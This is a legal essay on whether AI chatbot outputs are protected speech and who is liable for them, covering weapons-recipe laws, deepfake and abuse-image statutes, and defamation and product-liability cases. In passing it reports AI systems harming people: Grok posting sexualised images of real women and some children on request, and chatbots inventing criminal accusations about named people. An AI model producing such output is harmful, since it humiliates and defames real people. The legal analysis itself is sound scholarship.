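| Outputs aren't speech, and nobody has a right to receive them | Probably allowed | Allowed |
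| Readers and users have rights, but weaker ones than speakers | Probably forbidden, though it depends on the precedent a court follows | Probably allowed |
| Outputs are protected speech | Forbidden | Allowed if the law is narrow and the state can prove it is necessary |

Most people would want a state to be able to ban the recipe but not to dictate opinions, so the no-speech theory has a troubling result for politics. Branum, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, warned that under that theory a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Barthold recalls Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which Soviet librarians replace old histories with new ones. A government that controlled chatbots could make the same changes faster, and fewer people might notice.

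Defenders of the no-speech theory have a partial answer, since courts sometimes forbid the government to take sides even on unprotected speech. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on certain racist and religious insults. It accepted that the city could ban all insults likely to provoke a fight, but held that it could not ban only those on subjects it disliked. However, insults are speech, and a court that classed chatbots with padlocks might not extend that rule to them.

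A better answer would look at the state's reasons. A government that orders chatbots to blame corn dealers wants to control what people believe. Scanlon's original objection to such laws applies no matter who produced the argument, because it concerns what a state may do to its citizens' judgment. A court could therefore strike the law down to protect readers, even if it denied that the chatbot or its developer was speaking. But that ruling would give readers a right to receive the output, so Atkinson and his colleagues' version of the theory would no longer hold.

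On weapons, the danger is instead that speech protection could block safety laws. Salib expects that if outputs are protected speech, these laws will have to pass strict scrutiny or the *Brandenburg* test, and that the ones most likely to prevent a catastrophe would struggle. A law that requires models to refuse only complete weapons recipes is narrow enough to have a good chance, but Salib argues that effective rules have to apply broadly, and well before an answer would cause harm. For example, someone might ask dozens of innocent-looking chemistry questions instead of asking for a recipe, and a law that blocked all those answers would also block them for students.

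The government could still win under strict scrutiny. The ban on teaching peaceful skills to terrorist groups survived demanding review in *Humanitarian Law Project*, and its link to violence was much less direct than that of a recipe for nerve gas. A state could probably forbid detailed help with weapons that can kill thousands of people, if it can show that the help adds something to what people can find elsewhere. A broad ban on answers about chemistry would be harder to justify. Salib is probably right that this would reduce safety somewhat. But the broad ban would also harm students and researchers, and under the no-speech theory no court would have to consider that harm.

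So whether a model's output is covered as speech matters less for the extreme cases than people in the debate suggest, but it matters a great deal for moderately dangerous subjects, such as lock-picking or medical advice. Barthold argues that a ban on expert advice from chatbots would fail strict scrutiny, but strict scrutiny applies only if the answers are covered.

### Proving that a person wrote it

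Branum argues that if the First Amendment covers what people write but not what machines generate, somebody has to tell the two apart, and often nobody can.

Suppose a state requires a label on election messages generated by AI. A campaign volunteer tells an AI agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting its own messages. The volunteer wanted to communicate something but never saw these messages. If the original instruction counts as adopting them, the label burdens a person's speech. Otherwise, the constitutional objection to the label is weaker.

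Branum goes through the available tools:

- Programs that try to recognise AI writing are unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, and researchers have found that such programs often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for a machine's.
- A digital record attached to a file can show that someone used an AI tool, but not who stands behind the words.
- Systems that look for automated behaviour judge the account and not the text.
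- A credential can prove that an account belongs to a real person, but that person may be posting text that a model wrote.

The government or a platform might then settle for the easier task of checking that a real person is present. Branum fears that everybody would have to prove they are human before posting anything. She suggests that a state could defend such a rule as an incidental burden on human speech, much as Texas defended its age checks for pornographic websites before the Supreme Court. Such checks also put personal data at risk. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach may have exposed about 70,000 images of identity documents that people had submitted to prove their age. Anonymous writers would lose the most, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws that forced people to put their names on handbills.

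Branum's argument is convincing against a rule that covers everything people post on the internet, but much weaker when the source is known. A law that requires a chatbot company to block nerve gas recipes doesn't require anyone to find out who wrote them, since the text comes straight from the company's model. Branum accepts this, and also accepts that a court in a single lawsuit can examine prompts, drafts and testimony. She would ask whose rights a particular law burdens and whether the government can justify the burden. Answering those questions is harder for judges than declaring all model output speech or dismissing it as the product of a machine, but it wouldn't require them to trace the authorship of every post.

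### Later cases

As of December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. The case that has gone furthest concerns images. A 2026 Minnesota law forbids companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts when those parts don't appear in the original photo. Each violation can bring a $500,000 penalty.

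xAI sued in late July, a few days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech by its content. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that follows the litigation, he relied mainly on the company's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, and he didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, suspended the law while the appeal continues. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order consisted of one sentence and gave no reasons.

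Neither order resolves whether the images are speech. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to matter for a related question. Because the Minnesota law imposes strict liability, the Eighth Circuit may have to decide what a company must know or intend before a state can punish it for what a user makes with its model. A developer's lack of knowledge creates the same difficulty under laws on helping criminals.

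A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University could test the weapons question more directly. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct.

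### Outside the United States

European judges would probably find the question less important, because Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights explicitly protects the reader's right as part of the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, adds a right to seek information through any media a person chooses.

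The European Court of Human Rights has also read Article 10 broadly. Autronic, a Swiss electronics company, wanted to demonstrate its satellite dishes at a trade fair by showing Soviet television, but the Swiss authorities refused permission because the Soviet Union hadn't consented. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), the Court ruled for the company, holding that Article 10 protects companies as well as individuals, and the means of receiving information as well as its content. A chatbot company and its users could both rely on that reasoning, although the Court doesn't yet seem to have applied it to text that no person wrote.

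This broad coverage gives less protection than it would in America. A European government may restrict expression if the restriction is provided for by law, serves an aim listed in Article 10, such as national security or preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Judges ask whether the restriction is proportionate, and they don't start from a strong presumption against laws based on content. The Convention also expressly lets states license broadcasters. It doesn't forbid prior restraints, although the Court said in *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) that they call for its most careful scrutiny. The UN treaty has a similar test.

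A European state could therefore ban chatbots from helping people make nerve gas even if their answers count as expression. The arguments would be about whether the ban was clear and no broader than necessary. An order to give particular political answers would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show a legitimate aim. In July 2025 a Turkish court restricted access to some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Turkey is a party to the Convention, and in 2021 the Strasbourg court ruled against it for convicting a man who insulted the president on Facebook. Grok's readers in Turkey could invoke Article 10 without proving that Grok, or anyone at xAI, had meant the insult.

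Article 10 also lets governments protect people's reputations. In May 2026 a Munich court considered an AI Overview, a summary generated by Google's search engine, that had falsely accused two publishers of running scams. Stanger and Schneier recount that Google told the court nobody should trust such a summary without checking it. The court provisionally ordered Google to stop showing the summary and held the company responsible for it, rather than treating Google as merely the host of other people's content.

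## What about outputs that injure someone by themselves?

Some outputs do damage as soon as somebody makes them or shows them to others. Google's false summary, for example, hurt the two Munich publishers without any reader committing a crime. Two of the main reasons for treating words leniently don't apply to these outputs. The harm doesn't depend on a criminal acting on the output, and a fake nude photograph rarely has the innocent uses that a chemistry textbook has.

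### The child in the photograph

Paul Ferber, who ran a Manhattan bookshop, sold an undercover police officer two sexual films of young boys. New York convicted him of distributing sexual performances by children under 16. The state's highest court overturned the conviction because the law wasn't limited to *obscenity*, which is sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and has no serious value. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, but it usually protects other sexual material.

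In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and put sexual images of real children outside the First Amendment's protection, whether or not they are obscene. The Court's main concern was that making the films required abusing a child. Justice Byron White, as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, called them "a permanent record" of the children's participation and said that circulating them made the harm worse. Sales also gave producers a reason to abuse more children.

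In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state can't punish someone merely for keeping obscene films at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it refused to extend that right to sexual images of children, because Ohio was trying to protect the children, while Georgia had been trying to protect the viewer's mind.

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to images that only appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government couldn't rely on *Ferber*, because nobody had abused a child to make these pictures. It offered four other arguments, which its lawyers recently repeated in a case about AI images.

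| The government's argument | The Court's answer in 2002 | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Abusers show such images to children to groom them | A state can't ban material for adults because children might see it | The images look more real |
| The images encourage viewers to abuse children | The connection is too remote | Little, as research on the link is still inconclusive |
| Banning fakes helps to shut down the market for real images | If fakes were as good, few people would risk prison to make real ones | Developers have trained some image models on data that included real abuse images |
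| Prosecutors can't prove that the child is real | A state can't suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech | Generated images now fool many viewers |

The decision did not stop Congress from banning two kinds of generated image. The ban on "morphed" pictures, which alter an innocent photograph of a real child, stayed in force because nobody in the case had challenged it. The Court had protected only images that weren't obscene, so in 2003 Congress passed a new law against obscene ones, whether or not they show a real child.

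### When nobody can tell

Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, used the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. They charged him under the 2003 law with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a minor on Instagram. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Anderegg* that he couldn't be prosecuted for merely possessing them. The images were allegedly obscene, but they were in his home and showed no real child, so *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* protected him. The other charges remain. The court had "some misgivings" about the result, and two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance.

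One answer is that the realism of generated images changes nothing. *Ferber* was about the child harmed in production, and a model can make an image without a child. The government warned in 2002 that fakes would become impossible to tell from photographs, and the Court ruled against it anyway. Prosecutors can still win convictions for making, sending or receiving obscene images. In June 2026 a Missouri jury took about 50 minutes to convict a man who had used an AI website to depict celebrities as abused minors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026). The Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime drawings in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, although nobody could have mistaken those for photographs.

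The other answer is that *Ashcroft* depended on the state of technology in 2002, which has since changed. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but warned that if prosecutors could no longer prove that children in photographs were real, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images too. The two judges in *Anderegg* cited experts who think this may have happened. Investigators can waste time searching for children who don't exist, and an abuser can make a photograph of a real child look computer-generated. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the Court should at least reconsider its reasons, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, wants the Court to clarify the law.

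The second answer is clearly right about many generated images, because they still involve real children. The *Anderegg* judges mentioned research that found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image models. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes a web page with links to models that imitated 128 named victims of abuse. Circulating a new picture of one of those victims harms her for much the same reason as circulating the old ones did, so *Ferber*'s reasoning should cover it.

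Images of entirely invented children are a harder case. One compromise would be to make the accused prove that an image is synthetic. Someone who generated it may have saved the prompts, and Anderegg allegedly explained his to the minor, but someone who only downloaded it may not know where it came from. The *Ashcroft* majority thought that shifting the burden this way would raise serious constitutional difficulties.

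There is also little sign that fakes are replacing photographs, as the Court thought they might. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks these images, found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Its confirmed reports of all kinds of abuse material rose by 7%. Better detection could explain some of that rise, and the total includes generated images, so the figures are weak evidence either way.

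### Banning the generator

Britain has no equivalent of *Ashcroft*. Making, possessing or sharing realistic fake images of child abuse is already illegal there, so the government targeted the software used to create them. Under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating such images, which includes a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence wasn't in force when the act became law, and ministers had to set a start date.

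This is more like the American postal rule on master keys than a ban on pictures. Police would need to find only a generator that someone had made or adapted for the purpose, not any images. The government says offenders take ordinary models, train them further on abuse images or on photographs of a particular child, and sell the resulting models. It also says the offence won't criminalise AI developers.

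That promise depends on the words "made or adapted for use". A general image model isn't covered merely because it can produce illegal pictures, since its developer didn't build it for that purpose. The act also gives a defence to people who didn't know, and had no reason to suspect, what they had, and to people who were sent the generator unasked and didn't keep it too long. Ministers can authorise organisations to hold such generators for testing. Without that authorisation, a developer can't safely check what its own model will do.

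The same act extends Britain's existing ban on possessing manuals on abusing children to cover guides to generating abuse images. The law therefore punishes people for having either the tool or the instructions, whether or not the instructions are speech.

An American version of the tool offence would probably have a good chance in court if it covered only programs adapted for making obscene images or sexual images of real children. Eric Corley lost his case over a DVD program because the law applied to what the program did. But *Stanley* protects people who keep obscene images at home, and it isn't clear whether it would protect a program that makes them there.

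### Undressing real people

Adults shown in fake sexual images can't rely on *Ferber*, but in the United States they can now use the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). A fake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real picture. For images of adults, the law also requires that the publisher intended or caused harm, and it exempts matters of public concern.

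The act's second part applies to websites and apps where users post content. Since 19 May 2026, these platforms have had to let people report intimate images of themselves, and to remove an image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this part and has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply.

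The week before the deadline, the FTC reminded companies including Amazon, Meta, TikTok and X of their duties, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). After the deadline, the agency warned 12 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, that they could face fines, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The removal duty does not suit such sites well, because a site may give the picture only to the customer who ordered it, and the victim may never find out it was made.

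A platform also has to decide within those 48 hours without a judge's ruling. It risks a large fine if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but the act protects it if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Like the Los Angeles booksellers in *Smith v. California*, it has a strong incentive to be too cautious.

The Grok scandal showed the difference between making an image and publishing it. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X replied to photographs of women and told Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of them showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations into X, and California's attorney general investigated xAI. X first restricted image generation on the site to paying subscribers, then said it would stop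 Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

The Take It Down Act would have helped only some of these women. Its removal duty would not take effect for another four months, and a picture of someone in a bikini isn't an intimate image under the act. The act's criminal provision also requires *knowing* publication, which fits a user who posts a fake nude better than a company whose software posts one automatically. Minnesota's strict liability law, which xAI is fighting in court, avoids this problem.

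These outputs injure people even when nobody is deceived. A woman shown in a fake nude picture has to live with strangers looking at it, even if they all know it is fake. So a label saying "made with AI" does little for her, and neither does Brandeis's remedy of more speech. But because a fake reveals nothing true about her body, the privacy argument that courts have accepted for stolen photographs is weaker here. The better argument is that the picture uses her likeness to humiliate her.

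### Fake candidates

Political fakes are different because they mostly do harm by misleading people. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos as "Mr. Reagan", published a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. California soon passed AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election fakes, and AB 2839, which let people sue those who distributed them near an election. Kohls challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*, joined by X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

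Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He rejected AB 2655 under Section 230, a federal law that generally stops states from holding platforms responsible for what their users post, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026. Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment because it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

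The judge's result is easier to defend for fake videos of candidates than it would be for fake nudes. A candidate can reply to a false video in front of the same voters, and can still sue for defamation if it damages her reputation. Satire often works by putting invented words in a politician's mouth, and a law that makes a comedian explain the joke may ruin it. The argument for relying on a reply is weaker when a fake appears the night before an election, because the candidate has no time to respond.

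### False statements without a liar

Defamation law is the traditional remedy for a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. American plaintiffs usually have to prove both that the statement was false and that the defendant was at fault. Private individuals must normally show at least negligence. Public figures must show "actual malice" under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

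Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after a journalist asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a lawsuit. As the ABA Journal reported, ChatGPT falsely claimed that Walters had defrauded a gun rights organisation and embezzled its funds. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She gave three independent reasons, which Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out:

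- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact.
- Walters couldn't prove either negligence or actual malice.
- He couldn't show that he had suffered any damage.

The first and third reasons depend heavily on the facts of this case, since the only reader was a journalist who had reason to doubt what he read. The second matters much more for other cases. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents facts (*hallucination*), but the judge refused to treat that general knowledge as fault. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that actual malice required evidence that OpenAI knew these particular statements were false or probably false, and nobody at the company had seen them.

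Negligence is a lower standard, but it still requires a comparison with what a careful company would have done. A model produces false answers by the same process as true ones, so there is usually no single mistake to point to. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman was glad to see a weak claim fail, but warned that comparing a company with industry standards raises expensive disputes about what the industry is and which standards it should follow. He also reads the opinion as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucinations can never be guilty of actual malice. That would go too far, since such a company could still ignore a specific falsehood that somebody had reported.

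The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says Google did this. According to his complaint, he told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. An employee tried to help, failed and resigned. His lawyers wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. Over the next two months, he says, Google's AI produced 22 more false statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google doesn't argue that any of them is true.

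In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At that stage Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so the ruling is a weak sign of who will. The judge even accepted for now the claims that Google's AI had told 2,843,917 users falsehoods about Starbuck and had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him, though a chatbot that invents criminal records can easily invent a confession too.

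The warnings are Starbuck's best evidence because they could show that Google knew, but he still has to "bring home" that knowledge to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, those are the reporter and the editor. At Google, the lawyers who received his letters may have no control over the model, and the engineers who control it may never have seen the letters. The judge left the question for later, noting that creating and managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort".

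Even a perfect warning about one false accusation may not alert a company to the next one. A newspaper can stop printing an article it has retracted, but a model generates a new answer each time and can produce a different false accusation the following week. Google could block every answer about Starbuck, but that would also suppress true information about him.

The Munich publishers had an easier time because German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement without finding the company at fault. Because such orders are prior restraints, American judges have traditionally been reluctant to issue them, at least before a trial has established that the statement is false.

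## Who is liable when someone acts on a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot's mistake can also injure the person who asked the question. Tone mentions a 55-year-old Florida pastor who blames a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs, on bad medical advice from ChatGPT. Defamation law can't help someone like him, because the false statement wasn't about him. People harmed by acting on an answer mostly sue for strict product liability or negligence.

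### A hill missing from a chart

A plane crash shows how the two claims differ. On a snowy night in December 1972, a small jet approaching Adirondack Airport in New York hit Johnson Hill, killing everyone on board. The crew had a chart made by Jeppesen, a company that publishes landing charts for pilots who can't see the ground. The chart showed a nearby hill of 1,991 feet but not Johnson Hill, which is 2,257 feet high. The jet was flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear only the hill on the chart.

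Fluor, the company that owned the jet, sued Jeppesen. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to establish four things:

1. The defendant owed the injured person a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The defendant broke that duty.
3. The breach caused the injury, and the injury was a foreseeable result.
4. The plaintiff suffered actual harm.

Fluor failed at the second step. The jury found that Jeppesen hadn't been negligent and put all the blame on the crew, who had descended below the federal minimum altitude.

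Strict liability replaces the first two steps. The plaintiff has to show instead that the thing was a product and that it was defective. A product can be defective because it doesn't match its own design, because the design is unsafe, or because it lacks a warning. In California, jurors can find a design unsafe if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff produces evidence that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater.

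In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985), the California Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was wrong to stop the jury from considering strict liability. Jeppesen could have added the hill at almost no cost, and its own manual required staff to include the highest points. The crew had arguably misused the chart by flying so low, but a manufacturer has to allow for misuse that it can foresee. At a new trial, the jury could reduce Fluor's award because of the crew's mistakes, but Jeppesen could no longer avoid liability just by showing that it had been careful.

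### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two people went mushroom hunting with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and cooked and ate what they found. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, claiming that the book gave misleading information about the most deadly species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

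The readers who sued the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) lost in the Ninth Circuit. The court distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which aren't. It feared that if authors faced liability without fault, they would stop writing about anything that might hurt a reader, such as cutting down trees or keeping bees.

The mushroom hunters proposed limiting strict liability to books that teach people to do dangerous things. The judges thought nobody could draw such a line, because ideas often lead to action. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it publishes. Putnam didn't have to print a warning that the guide was incomplete either, because it would have had to investigate the guide to find out what was missing.

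Other courts had already ruled against a nursing student who tried a remedy from a textbook, the family of a man who died after following a diet book, and people injured in an explosion while following a metalsmithing manual. Bexis (2023), writing on a blog about drug and medical device law, calls *Winter* the most widely followed decision on this question and adds that many states limit product liability to tangible things.

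The mushroom hunters' best argument was that courts had treated Jeppesen's charts as products. The judges answered that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be like a compass. That remark didn't affect the outcome, but it is useful to people who sue AI companies.

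Mintz, in *Strict Liability for Commercial Intellect*, calls such distinctions between ideas and physical products artificial, and court cases about flight charts support this view. A chart is a physical object, but it causes crashes only because pilots rely on what it shows. *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981) concerned a crash near Las Vegas. The chart's words and numbers were correct, but two of its drawings appeared to have the same scale when they didn't. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was held liable for another chart even though, as *Spatial Products* (2008) explains, it had used government data.

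A better reason for the distinction is that a chart has a narrow purpose and a clear standard of success. Whether Johnson Hill belonged on the chart had a definite answer, and making Jeppesen pay for leaving it out doesn't discourage anyone from expressing an opinion. The same reasoning applies to part of the mushroom guide, since a description of a deadly species is either right or wrong. But a rule for factual errors would apply to every textbook and newspaper, and the court wasn't willing to extend liability that far.

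### A game, a song and a television series

Courts have thrown out some lawsuits over suicides, including one by Sheila Watters, who blamed her son's death on Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game he had played for years. She argued that its maker, TSR, shouldn't have distributed it to "mentally fragile" people and should have warned players of the danger.

Tone counts this among the cases that protect ideas from liability. The trial judge ruled for TSR on First Amendment grounds, but the Sixth Circuit, in *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), deliberately avoided the constitutional question and relied on Kentucky negligence law. The judges noted that TSR could keep the game away from every fragile person only by not selling it. TSR also had no reason to expect this death, since even the boy's mother hadn't foreseen it. Finally, courts usually treat a suicide as an independent act that breaks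 the link between someone's earlier carelessness and the death, with exceptions such as when a jailer knows that a prisoner is suicidal or when the person was too ill to understand the act.

The parents of John McCollum, who killed himself at 19, sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over the song "Suicide Solution". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Suit's End Upheld*, the company's lawyers compared Osbourne to Shakespeare, who they said isn't responsible for how an audience reacts to Hamlet's soliloquy. In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), the California Court of Appeal ruled against the parents, relying on the First Amendment and also holding that a teenager's suicide wasn't a foreseeable result of making a record.

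In a more recent case, Isabella Herndon killed herself in 2017 after watching *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series about a girl's suicide. Her family argued that Netflix's algorithm had used data about viewers to steer vulnerable children towards the show. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the lawsuit, writing, "Without the content, there would be no claim" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Liability for Netflix Over Teenage Suicides*).

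The family appealed and lost. In *The Estate of Isabella "Bella" Herndon v. Netflix, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held only that Bella's father had sued too late and that her brothers weren't entitled to sue, so the decision doesn't support the judge's reasoning on speech. It isn't binding precedent even on the points it decided.

The Twitter case that Tone relies on, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), was about harm to other people. In 2017 a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, arguing that the companies had let ISIS use their platforms and had recommended its posts to users. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the justices regarded the recommendations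 as passive help. They would have required strong evidence of assistance and guilty knowledge to hold the companies liable for failing to stop ISIS.

AI companies can cite *Taamneh* against claims that they helped a criminal, but the case interprets a federal terrorism law that requires knowing assistance. It doesn't settle whether a company was negligent under state law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also stressed that the ruling was narrow, as the law firm Akerman notes.

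### What a chatbot resembles

Suppose a forager sends a chatbot a photo of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and the forager ends up in hospital. Who is liable depends heavily on which earlier case the judge thinks this one resembles.

| If the judge compares the chatbot to | Strict product liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| A book | No | Usually not, since publishers don't have to check facts |
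| A chart | Yes, if it was defective | Yes, if the company was careless |
| A professional adviser | No, because advice is a service | Yes, if the advice was careless |
| A stranger | No | Rarely |

The argument for treating the chatbot like a book is that it hurt the forager only through words he chose to act on. Tone argues that strict liability exists because car buyers can't inspect an accelerator, whereas readers can weigh an idea and reject it. This is convincing for opinions but much less so for advice about mushrooms, since the forager asked because he couldn't tell which ones were safe.

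*Winter* is also a weaker precedent for negligence than it first appears, because Putnam had no duty to check somebody else's text, while a chatbot company has no separate author to blame. For a similar reason, Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks Section 230 wouldn't protect AI companies, since their programs compose the output themselves. *Winter* also left room for holding publishers liable when they take on responsibility for accuracy. In an earlier case, *Good Housekeeping* magazine had to face a lawsuit over a faulty product because it had given the product its seal of approval.

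The chart is a good comparison for an app that only identifies mushrooms, because the app has one purpose and testers can measure how often it is wrong. It is a poorer comparison for a general chatbot, which the same forager might use to write a poem. Still, the chatbot's answer about a mushroom is as factual as a chart, and people increasingly use chatbots as instruments. A judge might therefore classify particular uses instead of the whole system, but the company would then face strict liability whenever a customer relied on its chatbot as an instrument.

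Another difficulty is that Jeppesen mass-produced its charts, which courts distinguished from services tailored to one customer, such as an architect's plans. A chatbot company sells the same model to millions of people, but the model writes each answer for one of them, so the model looks like a product and the answer looks like a service. One of the main reasons for strict liability is that a seller can spread the cost of injuries among its customers. A company that sells subscriptions can do this, but few authors can.

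An adviser's liability depends on a relationship of trust, such as a psychiatrist's with a patient. Chatbots resemble such advisers in that they answer personal questions and may remember what a user told them last week, but AI companies usually warn users not to rely on chatbots as they would on a doctor.

Tone prefers to compare a chatbot's answer to advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a Pennsylvania coal operator taunted a business visitor until he jumped into a trench full of water and drowned. The court held that the taunting created no duty, because a mentally competent adult can ignore what he hears. Tone would treat general information from chatbots the same way, and would count their well-known tendency to invent facts as a warning to users.

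*Yania* does not help companies much when the user is a child or is severely ill. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) seems closer to what many families allege. A radio station broadcast a disc jockey's movements and offered a prize to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers raced after him and caused a fatal accident, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit found *Weirum* inapplicable because publishing a book is unlike urging on a live chase. A chatbot that spends hours encouraging one person to carry out a particular act is more like the radio station than the book publisher.

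For most factual questions, negligence seems a better fit than strict liability. It would let the forager recover damages if the company had ignored tests showing that its model often mistook deadly mushrooms for edible ones, but not merely because one answer was wrong. Tone's warning about caution is still serious, though, because a company could pay a great deal for a bad answer about cleaning chemicals or a leaking roof, but nothing for refusing to answer.

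### Blaming the design

Lawyers for injured users try to avoid *Winter* by suing over how a company built its chatbot. They object that it flatters users, imitates affection, encourages them to keep talking and doesn't check their age. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, told Bloomberg Government that generating text is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and doesn't communicate anybody's thoughts.

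Defenders of the companies answer that the design matters only because of what the chatbot said. Judge Rogers responded the same way to the complaint about Netflix's algorithm. Volokh adds that great literature is also meant to manipulate people's emotions, and that no jury should decide whether *Romeo and Juliet* is unreasonably positive about suicide.

Asking what the missing safeguard would have done makes it easier to settle whether a lawsuit is about a chatbot's design or its content. An age check or a limit on late-night use works the same way whatever the chatbot says, but a rule against romanticising death must single out certain ideas, so a lawsuit over its absence is much harder to separate from the content. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the product claims proceed only so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it.

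Some safeguards fall in between. Suppose a user says that he plans to kill himself tonight, and his family later argues that the chatbot should have ended the conversation or alerted someone. Such a safeguard responds to words, but the words are the user's own report of danger, not an opinion the company wanted to express. The user's messages also affect whether the company could have foreseen the harm. TSR knew nothing about the boy who played its game, whereas a chatbot may process hundreds of messages about suicide from the same person. In a criminal case it may matter that no employee read them, but in a negligence case a court can ask whether a careful company would have built a system that reacted to them.

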